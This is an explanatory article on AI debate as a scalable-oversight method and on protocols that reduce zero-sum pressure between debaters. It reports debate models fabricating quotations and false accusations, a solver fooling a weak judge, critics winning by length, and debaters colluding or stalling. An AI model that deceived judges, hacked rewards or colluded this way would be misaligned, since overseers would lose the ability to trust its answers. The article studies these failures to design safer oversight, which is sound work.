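# Debate protocols that reduce zero-sum pressure between AI debaters

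## How two-player debate works and what zero-sum pressure means

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily check. Two AI models argue before a judge, who is either a person or a weaker model standing in for one, and the judge's verdict determines each model's reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. Their game is zero-sum, meaning that each model gains exactly what the other loses, in the hope that this opposition will expose errors. It also rewards a model for defeating its opponent by any means the judge will accept. Researchers have since proposed several other protocols (sets of rules for who speaks, who judges and what earns a reward), which differ considerably in how much of that incentive they keep.

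### The problem that debate addresses

Developers train current AI systems largely through reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more common. This works best when a program can compute the score, for instance by running tests on code. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which an AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The resulting paper depends on dozens of small decisions, and a bad one may not be visible in the text. The agent could compute hundreds of subgroup statistics, pick the most surprising, and present it as if it had planned that analysis from the start. An expert reader might well miss this and give the paper a high score, which would train the agent to do it again.

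Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check directly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) frames it as the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when the system is more capable than the people judging it. In debate, a second model, as capable as the first, searches for faults, and the human has the easier job of deciding who won the argument.

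### The rules of the 2018 game

The basic game of Irving and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Both models see a question.
2. Each model states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing".
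5. The winner receives +1 and the loser −1.

The original rules specify only that each model maximises its chance of winning, which is most simply written as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, generalised these payoffs so that the first debater receives a number between −1 and 1 and the second receives the same number with the sign reversed. This makes debate a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain always equals the other's loss.

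Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of argument the debaters chose to contest, not the full case for either place.

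The debaters train by self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go and chess programs. A single model can play both Alice and Bob with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so each side always faces an opponent of about equal strength and both improve together. After training, the user can skip the debate and take the model's opening answer.

Both debaters in this game choose what to argue for, and they may agree, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Some later experiments removed that freedom. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the experimenters assigned each debater a statement, forbade it to concede, and told it that winning was the primary objective. Results from such games are better evidence of how well a judge can pick out the truth than of whether a model that is free to choose would argue for the truth.

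### Why a lie should be harder to defend than to refute

The method rests on the claim that in a debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie. An argument for a false conclusion must contain a false step, and the honest debater needs to find only one. The liar has to defend whichever step the opponent attacks, usually by inventing something else that is also open to attack. Irving and colleagues imagine two people arguing over a photograph that the judge cannot see. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat and that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims that it shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would continue above or below the spot. Bob now needs another explanation, and eventually they disagree about a detail small enough for the judge to look at.

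If the claim holds, a debater who lies against a competent opponent loses, and a model that maximises its chance of winning does best by telling the truth. Whether it holds is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the judge as well as the debaters. Irving and colleagues worried that people may simply side with what they already believe. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) added that the claim might fail outside topics where facts are easy to check, and that human judges might not cope with debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Kovařík and Carey found that debaters had incentives to confuse the judge or stall even in a toy version of debate where they could state only true facts.

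### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues also offered an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory they require. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm and looked at which problems it could settle with different kinds of help. Alone, the algorithm can settle problems in a class called P. If one AI gives it a proposed solution to check, it can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify even when they are hard to find, as with sudoku. If two AIs debate and play perfectly, it can settle problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, many problems outside it.

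In a debate with one statement each, Alice wins if she has a statement *x* such that, for every reply *y* Bob could make, the judge *H* still accepts her answer to the question *q*. In symbols, this is ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1. Because the debaters alternate, each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all", which lets the same judge settle harder questions.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 25 primes below 100, and 15 of them are below 50. Suppose Alice says there are 26 and, when she has to split the count, gives 15 for the lower half. That leaves 11 for the upper half, which has only 10, so Bob picks that half. Alice must split it again, Bob again picks the part with the false count, and after about seven rounds they reach a single number that Alice has misclassified. Apart from adding and subtracting, the judge only has to test whether that number is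 prime. Doubling the range adds just one round, so sixty rounds are enough for more than a billion billion numbers, which no judge could check one by one.

More recently, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that for any problem efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a calculation that takes a circuit of about a million logic gates, 23 bits are enough. Both this result and the earlier PSPACE result assume debaters with unlimited computing power who never miss a winning move. Real models fall well short of that, and Irving and colleagues themselves called the PSPACE result only an analogy.

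### The MNIST experiment

In 2018 language models could not yet hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only a few pixels of each image, while the two debaters saw all of it. Each debater declared which digit it would argue for, and then they took turns revealing pixels. They could not misreport a pixel, but they could choose pixels that misled. The experimenters made one debater honest and the other a liar, and counted how often the honest one won.

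When the judge saw six pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's public announcement of the work, explains the gain by saying that an image probably has more convincing pixels for the truth than for a lie. In these debates, the liar had to name its digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the debate, the honest side's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

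The result is modest by present standards. A search program, rather than trained models, chose the debaters' moves. It had full access to the judge and tried ten thousand continuations before each move. The debaters also had more information than the judge, which is different from reasoning better. The experiment showed that the rules could favour honesty under near-perfect play, but it did not establish whether training would produce such play.

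### Completeness, soundness and equilibrium

Theorists compare protocols by the guarantees they can prove. Completeness means that an honest player with a correct answer can succeed, and soundness means that a player with a wrong answer cannot expect to succeed.

An example from Li and colleagues shows both completeness and soundness. A judge will accept a claim if most of the published papers on the subject support it, and Alice lists two thirds of them as supporting it. If she has described each paper correctly, every paper Bob challenges will hold up and she wins, as completeness requires. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so Alice has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those on her list. Bob can pick one paper from the list at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of catching her. Ten independent tries raise that to about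 94%, and more tries bring it as close to certainty as the judge likes. This provides soundness without requiring Bob to read the whole literature.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. When the claim about the papers is true, Alice describing them honestly and Bob picking at random form an equilibrium, since Alice already wins and no other way of picking would help Bob. Honesty is also a dominant strategy here, meaning it is Alice's best choice whatever Bob does, though this isn't true of every protocol. Equilibria matter because self-play, when it goes well, should settle near one. The argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* assumes that training has come close to an equilibrium, and that near any equilibrium the system errs in only a small fraction of cases. OpenAI acknowledged in 2018 that no theory guarantees that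 self-play will get close to an equilibrium.

### Zero-sum pressure

These guarantees cover who wins, but not what a model learns to do to win. Zero-sum pressure is the reward a model gets for making the other debater lose, whether by finding real errors or by discrediting its opponent. Readers can judge how much of this pressure a protocol contains by asking three questions.

- Do the payoffs sum to a constant? If they do, the players' interests are directly opposed. The constant need not be zero, because adding the same amount to every payoff changes nobody's best move. The alternative is a game in which both players can do well together, as in the proposer-critic format that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested: the critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win or both lose.
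- Which act earns the reward? It may be winning the judge's verdict, locating an error, or predicting something accurately. Two games can have equally opposed payoffs and still train quite different skills.
- Is there an interlocutor whose credibility is worth attacking? There is wherever the judge relies on a speaker's word. In two of the five pairings of debater and judge that Elasky and colleagues studied, the judge checked the answer far less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony.

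In a two-player debate, one AI might write a piece of code and another review it, while a judge votes eight times on whether the code is correct. Each AI's reward is its share of the votes, so if six go to the author, the author receives 0.75 and the reviewer 0.25. If the reviewer finds that the program skips the last item in every list, shows an input that makes it fail, and wins all eight votes, it earns 1. It also earns 1 if the code is correct but it wins all eight votes by falsely claiming that the author misread the specification and quoting a contradictory remark the author never made. The rewards differ only if the judge can tell a real bug from a false accusation, and debate is meant for situations in which the judge's ability to do this is limited.

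Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve competition-style mathematics problems as Alice and to criticise the solutions as Bob. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the score. Here a weaker model acted as judge, and the two players' payoffs always summed to 1. Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge, and her accuracy peaked at 72.6% before declining. With a critic, her accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the true answers gave 77.3% accuracy.

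Bob's conduct was more mixed. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. When the experimenters weakened the judge, he routinely made up quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him. When they instructed him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, he often conceded early in training, but by the end he rarely did and behaved just as he did when instructed to attack. The experimenters also had to cap the length of his critiques, because in early runs without a cap he won almost every debate simply by writing so much.

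In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the same work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept much of this in exchange for a strict test. They compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney, who may lie, and point out that users only ever see Alice's first answer. But Alice and Bob were the same model with the same weights, so discarding Bob's speeches does not remove whatever the model learned while playing him. A model that has faced an opponent in every training conversation might come to treat others it talks to, including its users, as enemies to discredit. Bad habits have spread in a similar way before. Li and colleagues note that some systems that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to act dishonestly in unrelated settings. Whether competitive training breeds hostility is a separate question with its own evidence.

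## Whether debate payoffs have to be zero-sum

The most direct way to reduce zero-sum pressure would be to change the payoffs so that both debaters can do well in the same debate. Vojtěch Kovařík, who had built a formal model of debate with Ryan Carey in 2019, argued in 2020 that this would stop debate from working. Abram Demski replied with a scoring rule that is not zero-sum, but gave up much of his case for it after a long exchange with Rohin Shah, a fellow AI alignment researcher.

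### Kovařík's argument for opposed payoffs

Kovařík starts with a single powerful AI that answers questions. It gets a reward of 1 if people like its answer and 0 if they don't. He sets aside more dramatic dangers, such as the AI seizing control of its own reward, and assumes it cares only about the reward for its answer. Two problems remain. First, people find it hard to grade an answer on its own. Pancakes are a decent suggestion for dinner, for example, but it's unclear whether they should get full marks if the person would enjoy other foods more. Second, the AI learns to give answers that seem good, including ones with serious flaws that nobody notices.

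Debate addresses both by adding a second copy of the AI. Most people find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one, and each copy can earn the reward by exposing flaws in the other's answer. Each copy may also reply to criticism, because some apparent flaws aren't real and the critic would otherwise have too large an advantage.

The safety of the final answer depends on one premise, that a debater who notices a flaw in its opponent's answer gains by pointing it out. Zero-sum payoffs guarantee this, because whatever lowers the opponent's expected reward raises the debater's by the same amount. Kovařík argued that under any other payoffs, a debater may have to choose between exposing a flaw and protecting the total reward the two debaters share.

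His example is a debater that notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise its chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but not if the designers have decided that both debaters lose inconclusive debates.

Kovařík did not spell out the arithmetic, and his result depends on how one reads his figures. It holds if the debaters start level and speaking up adds 5 points to a debater's chance of winning whenever the judge is not confused. Silence then gives a 50% chance of winning. Speaking up gives a 55% chance in the 90% of cases where the judge follows the argument, or 49.5% overall. If confusion leads to a draw, and a draw counts as half a win, the other 10% of cases add 5 points, for a total of 54.5%, so speaking up is better. If confusion counts as a defeat,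 the total stays at 49.5% and silence is very slightly better. On the same assumptions, a debater stays silent under the joint penalty if its chance of winning is already above 45%, but with draws only if that chance is at least 95%.

The argument applies to debate used to check whether an AI's answer is safe. Kovařík accepted that penalizing both debaters for confusing the judge might be useful in systems with another purpose.

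### How shared rewards invite collusion

Rewards that can rise together cause a similar problem. Suppose the judge marks each answer out of ten, and each debater's reward is its own answer's mark. Both answers look worth 8, but each has a hidden flaw that would lower its mark to 3 if exposed. A debater that exposes the other's flaw still receives only 8, and drops to 3 if the other retaliates. Both do best by staying silent, so the judge accepts two bad answers.

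Now suppose each debater receives its own mark minus its opponent's. If both stay silent, each gets 0. A debater that exposes a silent opponent's flaw gets 5. If the opponent has exposed the debater's flaw, exposing the opponent's flaw in return raises the debater's payoff from −5 to 0. Exposing the opponent's flaw is now the better choice whatever the opponent does.

Kovařík and Carey summed up the collusive bargain as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". They expected it to arise if both debaters got a reward whenever both answers seemed good, or a penalty whenever the debate was inconclusive.

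Demski thought this worry treated the training process too much like a person. He compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. If training rewards each move only for its immediate result, the models learn to betray, because betrayal always earns more. Collusion would need a training method that accounts for later rewards, or a model that had developed long-term goals. This is a fair reply where criticism earns something immediately, but it does not help in the example with marks out of ten, where exposing a flaw earns nothing.

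Zero-sum payoffs do not entirely rule out cooperation, since two opponents can want the same thing if they disagree about the facts. In Kovařík's example, a man wants to eat something he believes is chocolate, and his enemy wants him to eat it because the enemy believes it is poison. Kovařík thought such cases would be rare between copies of the same model, which should have the same beliefs.

### Demski's scoring rule

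In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski agreed with Kovařík that debate is meant to expose hidden flaws, but he reached the opposite conclusion about payoffs. He assumed that every bad proposal has a "defeater", an explanation that could show a person why it is bad. He also assumed that misleading defeaters have defeaters of their own, so a debater can always answer a dishonest objection.

His game has the following rules.

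1. One AI makes a proposal.
2. The two AIs take turns to reply. After each turn the debate may end at random, and it also ends when neither has anything to add.
3. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement refutes the one before it, on the supposition that nobody will go on to refute the new statement.
4. A convincing refutation earns the speaker 1 point and costs the other player 2. Conceding earns 0, and so does saying something unconvincing.

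In Demski's example, a person finds a $100 bill and asks how to spend it. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that does not allow pets, and proposes bringing donuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the second AI gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first AI then replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. This convinces the judge too, so the first AI gains 1 point and the second loses 2. The second AI concedes, and both finish on −1. If the second AI had conceded at the start, both would have finished on 0.

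Each convincing refutation therefore lowers the debaters' combined score by one point, so the payoffs do not sum to a constant. Demski chose this because he wanted beaten debaters to give up. If a judge gives only a single verdict at the end, a debater that has lost the argument should keep attacking, since a slim chance of winning is better than none. Under turn-by-turn scoring, the debater can't recover points it has already lost, so another lie is worth telling only if it is expected to gain more points than it loses.

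Whether a debater does better by lying or conceding depends on the size of the penalty for being refuted. Suppose a convincing lie earns 1 point, and the opponent will refute it unless the debate ends first. If the debate ends first with probability *p* and the penalty is *c*, the expected value of the lie is 1 − *c*(1 − *p*), while conceding is worth 0.

- With a penalty of 1, the lie is worth *p*. This is above zero whenever the liar has any chance of getting the last word, so lying always beats conceding.
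- With a penalty of 2, the lie is worth 2*p* − 1. This is below zero whenever *p* is less than one half.

If the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, a lie gains 0.1 points on average under the smaller penalty and loses 0.8 under the larger. The smaller penalty, 1, is the one that would make the game zero-sum, since the speaker would gain exactly what the other player lost. That is why Demski believed scoring each turn required giving up zero-sum payoffs.

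He also hoped that training would not need to teach models to plan many moves ahead, because a statement's score depends only on the judge's reaction to it and on the reply that follows. He hoped, too, that both players could be honest at once. If developers ever had a tool for detecting lies inside a model, they could then penalise lying without putting one side at a disadvantage. Demski had assumed that standard debate always needs a liar, but he accepted Shah's point that two debaters who answer simultaneously can both tell the truth and draw.

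The rule relieves only part of the zero-sum pressure. It removes the incentive to keep arguing after being refuted, but a model still earns its point by defeating the other player, and the judge still decides what counts as a defeat. A code reviewer that invents a damaging quotation gains as much as one that finds a real bug, at least until the author replies. How strongly the rule discourages false accusations depends on whether the author can convince the judge that the quotation is invented.

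### Shah's objections and what Demski conceded

The penalty that discourages liars also discourages honest critics. Suppose a debater can truthfully refute an opponent's lie. The debater would gain 1 point for the refutation, but would then lose 2 if the opponent gave a convincing false reply. If the probability of such a reply is *r*, the expected payoff of refuting the lie is 1 − 2*r*, which is positive only when *r* is below one half. Otherwise the debater does better to concede to the lie. Shah considered this worse than standard debate, in which an honest debater has no reason to hold back. Demski agreed that the problem was serious and that keeping *r* below one half in every case was a demanding requirement. His only answer was that a liar might withhold its false reply for fear of another refutation, which assumes that the players are already mostly honest.

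Changing the size of the penalty doesn't remove the difficulty. If the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, liars give up once the penalty exceeds about 1.11. A critic who faces a 60% chance of a convincing false reply will speak only if the penalty is below about 1.67. A penalty between these two values would therefore work, but a higher one would keep the critic from speaking. This range narrows as false replies become easier to find, and no penalty works if the liar always has one.

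Shah also objected that the rule creates equilibria besides the honest one. Demski had already noticed some of this, and had compared his game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player can gain 1 point by making the other lose 2. A player that does not trust its opponent may sensibly resign at once to avoid a string of losses. This looks just like honest play, where the second player concedes because it has nothing to object to. Early resignations would also give the models little practice at refuting lies.

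Shah's most general objection applies to any scoring rule that depends on the judge. Suppose every argument, true or false, has some refutation that the judge would find convincing. Then the players can't use the game's outcomes to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. For any honest strategy there is a dishonest one that earns the same, so honesty cannot be the only equilibrium. Shah expected that either the second player would concede to whatever the first one said, or they would refute each other until the debate stopped and the last speaker won.

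Shah argued that ordinary zero-sum debate already favours honesty if true arguments eventually reach something the judge can check. As long as the opponent has to dispute some part of the honest debater's answer, the two can narrow their disagreement to a claim the judge can verify, much as in the prime-counting example. A dishonest debater then loses even if it keeps arguing to the end.

Demski replied that the opponent might not cooperate. He imagined a debater who proves that 2 + 2 = 4 by dividing the sum into three easier ones: 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. Its opponent disputes none of these and instead argues that 2 + 3 = 6, so 2 + 2 must be one less, or 5. Each debater can then demand that the other find the mistake first, and the liar can keep supporting its false sum with more false sums until the debate ends. Shah explained that he had meant a version of debate in which each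 side must challenge particular claims in the other's argument. Demski accepted the argument for that version.

Demski later added a note to *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* conceding that he had given little argument for non-zero-sum scoring. If a dishonest player can argue forever, he wrote, no judge can tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. He still hoped, more narrowly, that although convincing lies might always exist, they would be harder to find than honest refutations, so models would converge on honesty before they learned to lie well. This is a claim about training, and he had no experiments to test it. Demski also recognized that it would make his penalty mostly unnecessary, because a model that struggles to find lies can't argue forever anyway.

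Kovařík's argument against joint rewards and penalties mostly held up in this exchange. His broader claim that payoffs must be fully opposed was not proved, and work in economics suggests it is too strong.

### When a speaker can obscure instead of adding

*Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2024) models two parties, an accuser and a respondent, who compete for an audience's support. The accuser decides how much information to give about an uncertain fact, and the respondent sees this plan before choosing a response. In a constructive debate, the respondent can only add information. In a toxic debate, the respondent can only obscure what the accuser has revealed, for example by casting doubt on the accuser's credibility.

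They proved that when the parties' interests are directly opposed, a constructive debate has an equilibrium in which the audience learns everything, and a toxic debate has one in which it learns nothing. Under some further assumptions about the audience and the parties, these are the only equilibria. The result does not depend on what the audience believed beforehand.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose that 30 of every 100 accused people are guilty, and that the audience sides with the accuser only if it thinks guilt is more likely than not. The accuser wins no cases if the audience has no information, and 30 if the audience has full information. If the accuser were the only speaker, it could win 59 cases by labelling all 30 guilty people and 29 innocent people "suspicious", because just over half of the people with that label would be guilty.

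In a constructive debate this trick fails, because the respondent can reveal the rest of the facts and hold the accuser to at most 30 wins. The accuser therefore reveals everything itself, which guarantees those 30. In a toxic debate, the respondent can blur every report until the audience learns nothing from it, and the accuser wins no cases. The two debates have the same payoffs and differ only in the moves open to the respondent.

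Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk also worked out what happens when the parties' interests are not opposed. The table gives the equilibrium outcome in the clearest cases.

| What the parties want | Respondent can only add | Respondent can only obscure |
|---|---|---|
| Their interests are directly opposed | The audience learns everything | The audience learns nothing |
| Both prefer silence to any other outcome | The audience learns nothing | The audience learns nothing |
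| Both prefer full disclosure to any other outcome | The audience learns everything | The audience learns everything |

The middle row shows collusion. If both parties are better off when the audience knows nothing, allowing only informative moves does not help. But constructive debate can reveal the truth without fully opposed payoffs, as long as no other outcome would make one party better off without making the other worse off. In one of Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's examples, each party's payoff is the square root of its share of the audience. An even split then gives the two parties a larger total than a landslide does, so the game is not zero-sum. The debate still reveals everything, because full disclosure is the respondent's favourite outcome. A designer of AI debates could therefore make the players' payoffs less opposed without inviting collusion, provided that at least one player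 always stood to lose if information were hidden.

The model assumes a much better audience than AI debate can count on. The audience in the model knows both parties' strategies and draws the correct conclusions from what it hears, so a toxic speaker can leave it ignorant but cannot make it believe something false on average. But when Kenton and colleagues trained a critic against a weakened judge, the judge often believed the critic's invented quotations. The parties in the model must also settle their strategies before the facts are known, whereas AI debaters improvise.

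A ban on obscuring moves may not be enough when the judge has limited patience. In the toy version of debate that Kovařík and Carey studied, where lying is impossible, the judge stops listening after each debater has made *N* statements. If the answer depends on no more than *N* facts, either debater can reveal all of them alone, and the truth wins for much the same reason as in a constructive debate. If it depends on more, a dishonest debater can stall by revealing a true fact that looks damaging, so that the honest debater has to use a turn on a second fact that explains the first one away. With enough of these pairs, the judge stops listening before hearing the facts that decide the question. The dishonest debater also has an advantage on some questions because of their structure. If an answer is right only when twenty conditions all hold, the honest debater must show all twenty, while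 its opponent only has to avoid mentioning them.

### Rules for choosing the winner

A designer can also keep the payoffs zero-sum and change what a debater must do to win. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies a judge who announces in advance how the debaters' evidence will determine the winner. In its example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have tended to go with higher or lower economic productivity. The politician consults two economists, one on each side, and has time to check only four historical examples from each. An economist who submits an example that fails the check loses immediately.

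The politician believes that one side has 32 genuine examples to draw on and the other has 8, but does not know which side is which. Both economists can easily supply four, so the politician learns nothing when they do. The politician can solve this by stating an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The length of a name has no bearing on wages, but the economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that fit, so the politician can use the responses to tell who has more to choose from.

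Heckett and Conitzer turned this idea into a precise rule. An economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 different sets of four, while one with 8 can form only 70. Before the debate, the politician randomly highlights about one in every 222 possible sets. A highlighted set beats one that isn't, and for each pair of highlighted sets, a coin toss made in advance decides which wins. The economist with more evidence will have around 160 highlighted sets, while the other will usually have none or one. If the economists know each other's evidence, the stronger one can almost always find a set that beats everything the weaker one could submit. The politician then picks the right side at least 99.99% of the time.

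If the economists cannot see each other's evidence, the politician can rank all the possible sets of evidence at random and choose whoever submits the higher-ranked one. The chance of error is the weaker side's share of all the available sets, which here is 70 out of 36,030, or about 0.2%. The error falls more slowly under this rule as the gap in evidence grows, but Heckett and Conitzer proved that no rule can do fundamentally better in every case of this kind.

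The game is still strictly zero-sum, as in standard debate, because one economist must win and the other lose. But neither comments on the other, so neither gains by attacking the other's character or inventing quotations. Each wins by producing evidence that passes a check and fits a rule, so there is much less pressure to discredit the opponent.

This requires that the judge can verify every piece of evidence and that the side that deserves to win has much more of it. If a false claim has more true anecdotes in its favour, the rule will reward it. The debaters also have to understand a rule that covers about 65 million possible sets for each side. For debates in general, Heckett and Conitzer proved that deciding whether any rule would always pick the right winner is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Checking how well a given rule performs is much easier,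 as long as someone can write out the whole game.

### Scoring models by how well they predict each other

Elasky and colleagues tested joint payoffs in a proposer-critic format, where both players can win or lose together. Peer prediction goes further by removing the opponent. Economists developed it to get honest answers from groups when nobody can check the answers, as in crowdsourced surveys. It rewards an answer for helping to predict what other people will say. The reasoning is that someone who knows more about a subject can help predict even the mistakes that less informed people will make.

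Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted the method to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model called the "expert", which may be much weaker, tries to predict their answers. Scoring one model's answer takes three steps.

1. The expert estimates the probability that a second model will give the answer it actually gave.
2. The expert reads the first model's answer and makes the estimate again.
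3. The first model's score is the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one.

The first model scores log 2, or about 0.69, if its answer raises the expert's estimate from 25% to 50%, and −0.69 if its answer lowers the estimate to 12.5%. Every model takes each role in turn without knowing which role it is in, and the expert earns its own reward for giving accurate probabilities. One model's high score does not reduce another's, so all of them can score well.

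Qiu and colleagues give a theorem, already standard in work on peer prediction, for models and experts who all start from the same beliefs about how answers are correlated. Honest answering is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected reward. Models with different training data will not share the same starting beliefs, so the paper also proves an approximate version for participants whose beliefs differ. This version requires a large number of models and experts drawn from the same varied population, so that tailoring a lie to any one of them brings no advantage.

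The training experiment started with an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. The researchers trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. This restored most of the model's lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. In separate tests, AI judges did worse than random guessing when assessing deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap between the expert and the models widened, and it still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) is another proposal of this kind.

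These results are striking for a method that needs neither correct answers nor a capable judge, but the theorem does not rule out coordinated dishonesty. It shows that no equilibrium has a higher payoff than honesty, but others could have the same payoff. For example, if every model swapped "true" and "false", their answers would predict one another just as well, and an expert that had learned the swap would give them the same scores.

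Peer prediction also gives up what Kovařík most wanted to protect, because it asks models to report what they believe and doesn't directly reward them for finding flaws in each other's answers. If all the models have learned the same mistake from their training data, repeating it helps the expert predict the other models' answers, so a model can lose points for correcting it.

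## Cross-examination and flaws that nobody can locate

In 2019, a team at OpenAI tried to make debate more reliable by limiting what a debater could get away with saying, while keeping two opponents competing for one verdict. Their main addition was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent saved at an earlier point in the debate. This dealt with the dishonest use of words with shifting meanings, but the team then found another kind of dishonesty that cross-examination could not prevent.

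### The human debates at OpenAI

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) describe experiments in which people played every role. They reasoned that a physicist whom a layperson pays for answers that look good has little reason to get them right. Rules that made human experts answer honestly might also work for AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, the reader must work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a worse one. The judge knew less physics than either debater and had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

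At first, debaters wrote free-form messages of up to 350 characters, and the team showed the transcripts to workers hired online. Some of these workers rushed, so the team switched to capable, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still did not work reliably. A dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or answer with another question. When an honest debater asked what would happen if an iceberg's density varied from place to place, the opponent asked what "varying" meant and changed the subject. A dishonest debater could also break the problem down in a misleading way and reach the wrong answer through claims that were each true.

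The team responded with a more rigid structure. Each debater supported an answer with two to four short claims, objected to the other's claims, and accepted or contested each objection to its own. One contested objection became the subject of the next round, and this repeated until the disagreement was small enough for the judge to settle. Whoever won the last round won the whole debate. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

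### Words that change their meaning

This structure made it easier to exploit ambiguity. Suppose a dishonest debater says that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater supports this with two claims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater can defend the first claim by listing 2, 3 and 5, or the second by listing 5 and 7, but the total counts 5 twice. Because the debate follows only the claim that the opponent challenges, the judge never sees the debater defend both.

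The trick works with any term that has two readings, if the claim is true under one but the argument needs the other, under which the claim is false. The ambiguity is easy to clear up in the primes example and much harder in the physics debates. One debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement increases and water spills over the side of the tub. If "the iceberg" means the ice together with the air, its displacement does not change. If it means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but this does not make the water spill. The opponent had 250 characters to explain this to a judge who already found displacement confusing. The judge could not simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters were ambiguous too.

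### How cross-examination works

The rules of Barnes and colleagues add the following steps.

1. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later in the debate, the opponent picks an earlier statement and writes a question about it, of up to 200 characters.
3. The saved copy answers in up to 200 characters. It knows nothing of what happened after the statement.
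4. The opponent may repeat the question a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.
5. That question and answer enter the transcript in place of an argument, with a note of who was answering.

In the debate about primes, the opponent asks the saved copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy cannot tell which of its two claims the opponent plans to attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it excludes 5, the second claim is false, because 7 is the only prime left. If it includes 5, the two ranges overlap and the opponent can attack the addition instead.

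The copy might also answer at random, so that the opponent might attack the wrong place. But if it is equally likely to say yes or no, the chance of getting the same answer ten times in a row is only 1 in 512. If the answers differ, the opponent can show the judge one that contradicts the debater's present position.

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Elizabeth Barnes said she had first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but this was hopeless because a debate can go in too many directions. The idea of questioning an earlier version of the debater came out of a conversation with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar technique in complexity theory. A saved copy commits the debater to all its answers without anyone having to write them down.

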